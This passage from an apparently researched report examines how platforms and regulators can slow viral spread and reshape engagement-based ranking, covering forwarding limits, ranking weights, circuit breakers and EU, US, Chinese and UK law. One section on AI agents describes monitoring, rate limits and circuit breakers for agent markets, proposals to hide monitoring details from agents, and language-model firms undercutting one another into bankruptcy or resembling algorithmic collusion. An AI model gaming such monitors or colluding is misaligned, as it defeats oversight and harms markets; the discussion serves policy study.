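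de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated these limits on networks of real political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. Compared with the limit of 256, a limit of five slowed the spread by as much as a hundredfold, but highly shareable messages still reached nearly everyone. That result is partly built in, because people in the basic simulation never lose interest in a message. On the real networks, 80% of the images that appeared in more than one group lasted no more than two days. A delay can therefore reduce a message's final audience, especially if its subject is an election tomorrow.

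In April 2020 WhatsApp tightened its forwarding limit so that a message that had already passed through at least five chats could be sent to only one chat at a time. It reported a 70% fall in the number of such messages. That is impressive for a rule that ignores content, but the figure may overstate the effect, because copying the text into a new message resets the count.

A cap on reshare depth uses the same principle. The share button disappears after, say, two steps from the original post, and anyone who wants to pass the post on has to copy it. The cap has little effect on ordinary posts. With a branching ratio of 0.5, it reduces the expected cascade from 2 shares to 1.75. With a ratio of 1.2, it limits the expected cascade to 3.64 shares, when the cascade could otherwise grow until the audience ran out.

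*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for targeting the depth of share chains. The review draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, some of whom reported that the link between high engagement and low quality was especially strong for posts with long chains of shares. But useful news also spreads through shares. When researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds in 2020, those people saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events.

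Friction slows sharing without removing the share button. Before the 2020 US election, Twitter opened a comment box whenever someone pressed the retweet button. The company reported that total sharing fell by 20%, but sharing did not become noticeably more thoughtful, as 45% of the added comments were a single word. Twitter restored the old button in December.

Accuracy prompts are meant to target false content more selectively. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, by Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, reports experiments during the pandemic in which people judged the accuracy of one unrelated headline before deciding what they would share. This nearly tripled the gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines. A replication by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues found a much smaller effect. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological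 Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, notes that such measures threaten free expression less than system-wide changes do and depend less on companies' cooperation, but may also be less effective.

### Combining several weak limits

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, estimated what several modest measures could achieve together. They fitted a model to 454 bursts of misinformation on Twitter during the 2020 US election, covering about 10.5 million posts, and then reran the bursts with different limits:

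| Simulated measure | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove every post on the topic after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove every post on the topic after four hours | 55.6% |
| Reduce "virality" by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Prompts that reduce sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

The circuit breakers' 10% cut in "virality" in the third row is a larger intervention than it looks, because the expected number of posts in this model depends exponentially on virality. If a topic is running at 1,000 times its baseline rate, a 10% cut brings it to 1,000<sup>0.9</sup>, or about 500 times the baseline, which halves the expected number of posts in the next five minutes. To achieve this, a platform would have to do much more than show the topic to 10% fewer people.

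The first three rows also assume that the platform acts on every burst. In the modest combination, breakers apply to only 5% of bursts, so on average they can account for at most about five points of the 53.3% reduction. Most of the rest must come from the prompts and from banning accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. The effect of the bans is uncertain. The paper gives a 30% reduction from the accounts that Twitter had already removed, but an interval of 10.2% to 22.7%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

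Combining measures still makes sense, because several small reductions in the branching ratio multiply. Three measures that each cut the ratio by 10% would lower it from 1.2 to 0.87. Bak-Coleman and colleagues have not tested the combination on a live platform, and their model includes neither a ranker that could respond to it nor a second platform that people could move to.

### Changing what the ranker maximises

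Platforms can limit speed without changing the ranking formula. They can also add terms to the formula for things other than engagement, such as survey answers. At the time of the workshop, five of the seven platforms used surveys about individual items, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Platforms survey a few users and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer.

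In the earlier choice between a careful article about a budget and a provocative post, the article scored 0.10 and the post 0.27 with a comment weight of 5. Suppose the viewer would call the article worth their time with probability 40% and the post with probability 15%. If the platform multiplies this probability by a survey weight and adds the result to the score, the article wins once the weight exceeds 0.68. At that weight, the 0.25 difference in probability makes up the 0.17 difference in score.

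Real predictions are much less certain. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically about 0.2, so the predictions explained roughly 4% of the variation in answers. A weak model predicts something close to the average for every item. If it gave the article 30% and the post 25%, the survey weight would have to exceed 3.4 to reverse the order.

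Even so, survey predictions can have a measurable effect. When Facebook added "worth your time" predictions to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. A survey of randomly chosen users is also harder to game than likes or reports. But the company has a lot of freedom in choosing the question. Former employees have said that Facebook chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

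Quality weights raise or lower an item's score whoever is viewing it. Human raters or classifiers might score posts as informative, clickbait or spam, or the platform might use bridging-based ranking. These weights reduce engagement at first, and the results can reverse later:

| Platform and change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms for a random group | After one month, about 0.4% more posts seen | After two years, lower overall activity |
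| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | After three weeks, 0.5% less watch time | After three months, more watch time than in the comparison group |

Most launch tests last one or two weeks, so they would have led to the wrong conclusion in both cases. A long-term holdout test avoids this problem by keeping a random group of users on the old system for months or years. Like the field experiments on individual feeds, it does not measure how creators and rival platforms respond. A company losing users this quarter may not wait two years for the benefit, and its competitors may not wait that long either.

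User controls avoid the question of what counts as quality by letting people decide for themselves, but only a few per cent use any control beyond following accounts. Defaults matter far more. Only 0.72% of Instagram users hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. The few people who use controls still provide useful data. Facebook added a model that predicts dislikes, trained on signals such as taps on the X that hides a post, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

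None of these changes has had much effect on broad outcomes. In platform experiments lasting one to six months, they typically shifted measures of well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

*Better Feeds*, a set of guidelines that the Knight-Georgetown Institute published in 2025, recommends that platforms disclose the data and weights they use. It also recommends that they offer every user a feed designed for long-term value and make it the default for minors. Finally, it calls on platforms to run holdout tests for at least a year, publish the results and have them independently audited.

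Platforms have adopted the parts that suit their products. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which lets people see and edit the topics it uses to choose their Reels. In January 2026 Meta's engineers described a model for Facebook Reels that learns from surveys about whether videos match viewers' interests, and reported that it raised both engagement and satisfaction. X published its weights in August. No large platform appears to publish the results of year-long holdout tests, which would be the best evidence on whether these changes help users.

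### Changing what the ranker learns from

Designers can also make a ranker learn less from patterns it created. Besides using exploration, they can give less weight to clicks that resulted mainly from an item's position.

Suppose 60% of people look at the first item on a page and 10% look at the tenth. If the system divides each click by the chance that the person saw the item, a click in first place counts as about 1.7 and a click in tenth place as 10. If 100 people visit the page, an item that appeals to one person in five would get 12 clicks in first place and 2 in tenth, and both counts become 20 after the correction.

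This correction adds noise, since a single accidental tap in tenth place also counts as 10. It can't help an item that nobody saw, either. Reweighting of this kind did well in Chaney and colleagues' preliminary test, but a platform can only correct for exposure that it recorded itself. People may click on a clip on Instagram because it is famous on TikTok, and Instagram can't correct for the exposure on TikTok.

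Separating agents' activity from people's would protect the data in a different way. The closest test, *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026), simulates a campaign in which coordinated accounts repeatedly interact with chosen items. The campaign raised those items' share of ordinary users' recommendations by 47 percentage points when the recommender ranked music by popularity, but had almost no effect when recommendations were random.

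In a simulation, penalising items that attracted synchronised activity reduced their exposure in all six combinations of dataset and ranker. Demoting popular items gave erratic results, because it also affected items that were popular for ordinary reasons. Making the list more varied tended to increase the campaign's share slightly. But the simulation assumed perfect detection of synchronised activity, whereas a real detector would also flag fans, protesters and people responding to a flood. The simulated coordinated accounts also followed a fixed plan, so they did not adapt to the penalty.

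### Rate limits, identity and reputation for AI agents

A rate limit caps how many actions an account can take in a given time. In the earlier mixed-feed example, one account in a hundred was an agent that viewed 50 times as many posts as a person, so agents made up about a third of views. If a rate limit cuts this to five times as many, their share falls to about 5%, well below the 29% at which they changed the ranking. But if the agents' owners respond by opening ten times as many accounts, so that about one account in ten is an agent, the agents' share rises to about 36%.

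Rate limits therefore depend on knowing who owns each account. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every agent in a market should have a cryptographic identity tied to a legally verified owner. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper from the same Google DeepMind researchers, also suggests proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a distinct human. One version scans people's irises, and another has verified people vouch for others. Both reduce anonymity, which some users need for good reasons.

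With stable identities, agents can build reputations. A marketplace might issue a signed record of each completed sale, or require a deposit that an agent loses if it cheats. Reputation, like the credibility correction for user agents, works less well against sellers whose honesty changes. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a tiny tax on each interaction to discourage agents from flooding others with messages, and acknowledge that the tax has risks.

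The paper proposes circuit breakers with several levels for agent markets. A sudden rise in transactions, or one group's control of an unusual share of resources, would first lead to higher fees or rate limits for the agents or part of the market involved. A more serious case would stop all non-essential activity. Each halt would lead to an analysis, and trading would resume once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This is more flexible than a single on-off switch, but the paper gives no thresholds and reports no tests.

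Researchers have tested very few of the limits in this section with several algorithms that react to one another. The exceptions include Wang and Saxena's traders, which do not learn from experience but respond to prices that other traders have moved, and Zheng and colleagues' simulation of the credibility correction. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), language models running competing firms undercut one another until prices fall below cost and many firms go bankrupt. Firms that refuse to sell below a minimum price restore stability. That remedy needs care, because sellers who all refuse to cut prices can look like the algorithmic collusion that Xu and colleagues studied.

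### Who sets the thresholds

In the US stock market, one rule for pausing trading covers every exchange, and regulators must approve it. On social media, each company would choose its own threshold, and a post that one platform paused could keep spreading on another. The Knight First Amendment Institute's paper on feeds compares them with cars, which independent agencies can crash-test. Outsiders can't run an equivalent test on a feed, so they couldn't check whether a company's threshold was sensible or whether it applied the rule to its favourites.

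A circuit breaker that pauses fast-spreading posts would often raise false alarms because most of these posts are harmless. Suppose 1,000 posts a day trip it and 50 of them are seriously misleading. The platform would also pause the other 950, and reviewing all 1,000 at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours a day. A higher threshold reduces the work but lets misleading posts spread further before the platform pauses them. During an earthquake or an attack, the number of fast-spreading posts and the harm from delaying a true one rise sharply.

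Wang and Saxena measured this trade-off in their simulated market. In a calm hour, the fast rule halted 400 traders modelled on DeepSeek 0.6 times on average, and 400 modelled on Gemini 2.4 times. A looser threshold reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. Combined with loss limits, it still prevented most of the harm. The rules helped even when the bad news was true, because without them the AI traders pushed the price well below the asset's new value.

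That last result probably doesn't carry over to feeds. In the simulated market, other traders kept buying and selling during the halt, so the price still reached the right level. If a platform pauses an evacuation notice, other people may not pass it on. Platforms could exempt emergency services and established news outlets, but the first reports of a disaster often come from ordinary people. A milder response, such as recommending posts to strangers more slowly, would do less damage when the breaker is triggered by mistake.

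People would also learn to game the thresholds. A campaign could post a hundred versions of the same claim and keep each one just below the limit, or use bots to share an opponent's post until it tripped the breaker. Twitter users have reported and hidden posts strategically to help their own side. Cunningham and colleagues report that some platforms respond by capping the influence of such signals or giving less weight to users who misuse them.

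Tomašev and colleagues propose hiding the details of monitoring from the agents in a market, which makes gaming harder but also prevents public scrutiny. A platform could instead publish the rule and the range of possible thresholds, and pick the exact value at random for each post. Auditors could check the rule afterwards, while a campaign that wanted to be sure of staying below the limit would have to aim for the bottom of the range.

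## Legal limits on engagement-based feeds

No major law appears to limit how fast posts can spread or require a circuit breaker. Legislators have instead required platforms to assess their own risks, restricted personalised feeds for children, or required platforms to let users turn personalised feeds off.

### What the EU requires of the largest platforms

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) places its heaviest duties on very large platforms and search engines. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, or a tenth of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026).

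Under Article 34, each company must assess the risks its service poses, including those to fundamental rights, minors and mental health. It must do so at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The assessment must consider how the design of the recommender system affects these risks. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, which can include changing the recommender.

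The DSA does not ban engagement optimisation or set a limit on repetition. The company first judges how much repetition is too much, and auditors and the European Commission, the EU's executive, check that judgement.

Article 38 requires each recommender system to have at least one option that does not use profiling (reproduced in Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul this duty for its shop, but lost (CURIA, *Amazon EU Sarl*, 2025).

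A platform can still rank a feed by engagement without profiling anyone. TikTok's version of such a feed shows videos popular in the user's region and around the world, so other people's reactions still determine what appears. In Germano and colleagues' model, this kind of popularity ranking is enough to push readers towards the extremes if it gives shares a lot of weight.

The option is also useful only if people find it. Christel Schaldemose, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, wanted personalisation off by default, but the proposal failed, according to *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) advises platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching people back to the profiled feed after they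 had opted out.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In February, its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Gizmodo's *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*. The July findings concerned minors' accounts. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that minors can make their accounts public, and that TikTok may then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to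 any user.

The November findings examine the ranking itself most closely. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November, describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The full press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), adds that the algorithm prioritises viewing time over people's choice to see less of something.

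An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a teenager keeps watching weight-loss videos but would rather not see them:

| | Weight-loss video | Cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of watching to the end | 70% | 40% |
| Chance of tapping "not interested" | 5% | 1% |
| Score with weights of 1 and −5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Score without viewing time | −0.25 | −0.05 |

The weight-loss video ranks higher as long as viewing time counts toward the ranking, even though the teenager is five times as likely to reject it. The weight on "not interested" would have to be below −7.5 to reverse the order.

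*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos, rely more on explicit preferences and make its controls easier to use. The Commission also wants the algorithm tested regularly. Removing viewing time would fix the example above but not every rabbit hole. If the teenager likes each weight-loss video, a ranker that learns from likes will recommend more of them.

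Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials said such videos could look harmless individually but do damage through repetition. The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers, and also obtained internal documents. They are keeping the test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, so outsiders cannot yet judge how good the tests were.

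TikTok's own risk report partly supports the complaint about assessment. In it, TikTok acknowledges that repeated exposure to what it calls "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok includes this risk in one broad category, which it rates medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. The evidence for the lower rating includes removals of videos that break TikTok's rules. But the main safeguard, a set of "dispersion" models that break up runs of similar videos, acts on videos that TikTok allows, so counting removals cannot show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

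TikTok says the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control. It can now examine the evidence and reply. The finding is not yet final. If the Commission confirms it in a final decision, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). It has also proposed a KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. The Act's effect would depend heavily on the word "solely", since a platform might comply by giving a tiny weight to predicted survey responses.

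### Parental consent in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 976 of 2024 targets "addictive feeds", which it defines as feeds that select or order users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Posts from accounts the viewer has chosen to follow can fall outside the definition. A list of the most popular posts that is the same for everyone apparently can too.

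Rijo (2026), in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, describes the main provisions of California's law. A platform may not give anyone under 18 an addictive feed without verifiable parental consent. It must limit their access to such feeds to one hour a day by default, and only a verified parent can change this limit. From January 2027, platforms must also check whether their Californian users are adults.

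TikTok, Meta and Google each challenged the law in November 2025. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed provisions while the cases continue. TikTok appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and the appeal was pending in early November. Courts had already blocked other parts of the law, including limits on notifications and a default that hid like counts.

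New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, uses a similar definition and requires parental consent for under-18s. It has no one-hour default, but it bars notifications about addictive feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees. The act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules proposed in September 2025.

### Trials over addictive design

American plaintiffs have also sued platforms for designing harmful products. They focus on design because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

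In the Los Angeles case in which Mark Zuckerberg testified, a young woman said that using social media as a child had harmed her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded about $6 million in total. The case was a bellwether, a test case that helps lawyers value thousands of similar claims. In the same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety.

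These verdicts are weak evidence about the effects of ranking. The Los Angeles plaintiffs complained about autoplay, notifications and beauty filters as well as recommendations, so the verdict does not isolate the effect of ranking. A settlement can change a product sooner than a verdict, but it may leave the ranking mostly unchanged. EU officials told Martin that TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

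### China and the United Kingdom

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, forbid providers to use models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the system has given them. Providers whose algorithms could influence public opinion must register them with the government.

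From November 2024 to February 2025, China's internet regulator ran a campaign against "information cocoons", manipulated trending lists and price discrimination. In September 2025 it disciplined Weibo, Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu over trending lists that it said gave too much space to celebrity gossip. In a sense, the rules limit how far novelty can displace depth, but they also require providers to promote "mainstream values". The government can use the same power to demand less criticism of itself.

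The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act regulates children's feeds mainly by type of content. Since July 2025, the regulator Ofcom has told risky services, through its codes, to keep pornography and material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommendations. Services should also give less prominence to other harmful material, such as violent content and dangerous challenges. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

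The laws differ most clearly in what they give a 15-year-old whose family changes no settings:

| Law | Feed for a 15-year-old by default |
|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | Personalised, with the platform's own safeguards |
| California, SB 976 | Not personalised |
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Not personalised |
| China, 2022 rules | Personalised, but the platform may not induce addiction |
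| UK, Online Safety Act | Personalised, without the most harmful types of content |

### Whether a ranking is speech

TikTok argues that the For You feed is its own editorial speech, much like a newspaper's choice of stories. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated platforms' moderation choices as protected expression, but it did not decide whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave.

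Judge Davila distinguished personalised feeds from moderation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, quotes his description of such a feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows someone cat videos because it predicts that the person will watch them, not because its managers think cats are good, whereas banning self-harm content expresses a value.

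Describing the feed as a mirror is incomplete, because X also had to decide that a predicted reply should count as much as ten predicted likes. But if X chose that ratio only to raise engagement, the choice is little evidence of which posts X considers good, so the judge's distinction still holds, though less strongly.

The judge's reasoning could make a platform that adds quality weights harder to regulate than one that ranks purely by engagement. TikTok's dispersion models, for example, reflect a judgement that too many sad videos in a row are bad for people, so under this reasoning they look more like protected speech than the part of the ranking that maximises viewing.

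The Commission avoids part of this dispute by asking TikTok to change its ranking rather than remove anything. Some creators would still lose reach. A classifier that spreads out videos about eating disorders may also spread out videos by people describing their recovery, which somebody in recovery might want to watch one after another.

### Personalisation, harm and opting out

Personalisation is useful because there are too many posts for anyone to look through. TikTok says in its complaint that people in the United States uploaded more than 7 billion videos in 2025. A list of the most popular videos serves people with unusual interests badly, and people can follow only accounts they have already found. In Milli and colleagues' experiment, Twitter users slightly preferred the engagement-based selection overall, though not for political tweets.

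Platforms can also point to mixed evidence of harm. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found that changing adults' feeds affected their general well-being. But Stray and colleagues' experiment did not include children, and an average can hide effects on a small group. If a feed lowered the well-being of 2% of users by half a standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, too little for that experiment to detect. An average could also hide benefits to a small group, such as isolated teenagers who find others like themselves through personalised feeds.

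The legal standard determines who loses when the evidence is mixed. The DSA covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so the Commission does not have to prove that the feed made a particular person ill. If American courts treat ranking as speech, a state would need much stronger evidence to justify restricting it.

The case for protecting minors is stronger if people cannot easily protect themselves. According to Martin, the Commission found that refreshing TikTok's feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) describes similar complaints from users.

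Reminders that people can dismiss seem to do little. TikTok already gives under-18s a 60-minute daily limit, which many can extend themselves. In a test, the limit cut use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents from a Kentucky lawsuit that NPR reported in 2024. A limit that only a parent can lift would probably do more, though teenagers can lie about their age. Checking everyone's age makes lying harder, but adults then have to give up some privacy to use the app.

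Gathering better evidence can put users at risk. An internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, found that the company had excluded about 10% of users, as a control group, from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Martin writes that the group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The case is a serious objection to year-long holdout tests of safety features, although it does not establish that the missing changes would have saved him. A platform could limit the risk by leaving vulnerable users out of the control group and stopping the test early if the feature clearly helps.

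### What a duty on one platform can miss

None of these laws appears to require anyone to assess the combined effect of several platforms' algorithms. Article 34 of the DSA requires companies to make each risk assessment "specific to their services". A company may consider what its rivals' ranking algorithms do, but it has no duty to measure this and no access to the rivals' logs.

The European Board for Digital Services, in which national regulators meet, would be the natural body to examine risks across companies, because it must report each year on the most prominent and recurrent ones. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that the Board's first report mostly summarised what platforms had published and did not compare risks across services. Comparison would be hard because companies rate severity differently. Snapchat uses three levels,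 Pinterest four and TikTok five, while Google uses no scale. X mentions a "multi-platform risk environment" in its assessment, but mainly to explain why it cannot prevent all misuse.

An assessment of one service can miss a problem that arises only when services interact, as with the linked platforms A and B, which were each stable alone. A platform could also pass its yearly assessment and then, without changing its code, enter runaway feedback when a new rival joins the market.

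California's one-hour default limit applies to each service separately, so a teenager with parental consent on three apps can spend three hours a day on personalised feeds. If the Commission required TikTok to make its feed less absorbing, some users would probably move to Reels or YouTube Shorts, as they did when TikTok was unavailable. TikTok's own figures would then overstate the benefit to those users.

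Some rules apply across companies. The DSA allows for voluntary codes of conduct and for crisis protocols that coordinate several platforms' responses (Council of the EU, 2022). The protocols are temporary measures for extraordinary circumstances, so they do not cover everyday ranking. China's guidelines for a "minors' mode" include limits on a child's total phone time, which apply across apps but do not address how the apps' algorithms affect one another. The Los Angeles jury also considered two companies together, assigning 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. This split assumes that each company's share of the harm can be separated, but if two rankers amplify each other, part of the harm would disappear if either one stopped.

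AI agents fit these laws even less well. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Bot Mutiny, so OpenAI must assess the risks of that service. But a user agent that only reads and buys on its owner's behalf may not count as a platform or a search engine. Thousands of small agents could together change what a shop's ranker learns while each stayed far below the threshold of 45 million users. Platforms must consider automated exploitation of their services, but that description fits spam bots better than a legitimate shopping assistant.

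The Commission could start to measure these effects without a new law. If it makes TikTok change its feed, it could ask Meta and YouTube for records of how their users' time on the platform and recommendations change over the same months. The DSA also lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, so a team could seek matching records from several of them. The request would have to come before TikTok's change so that the companies keep the right data.
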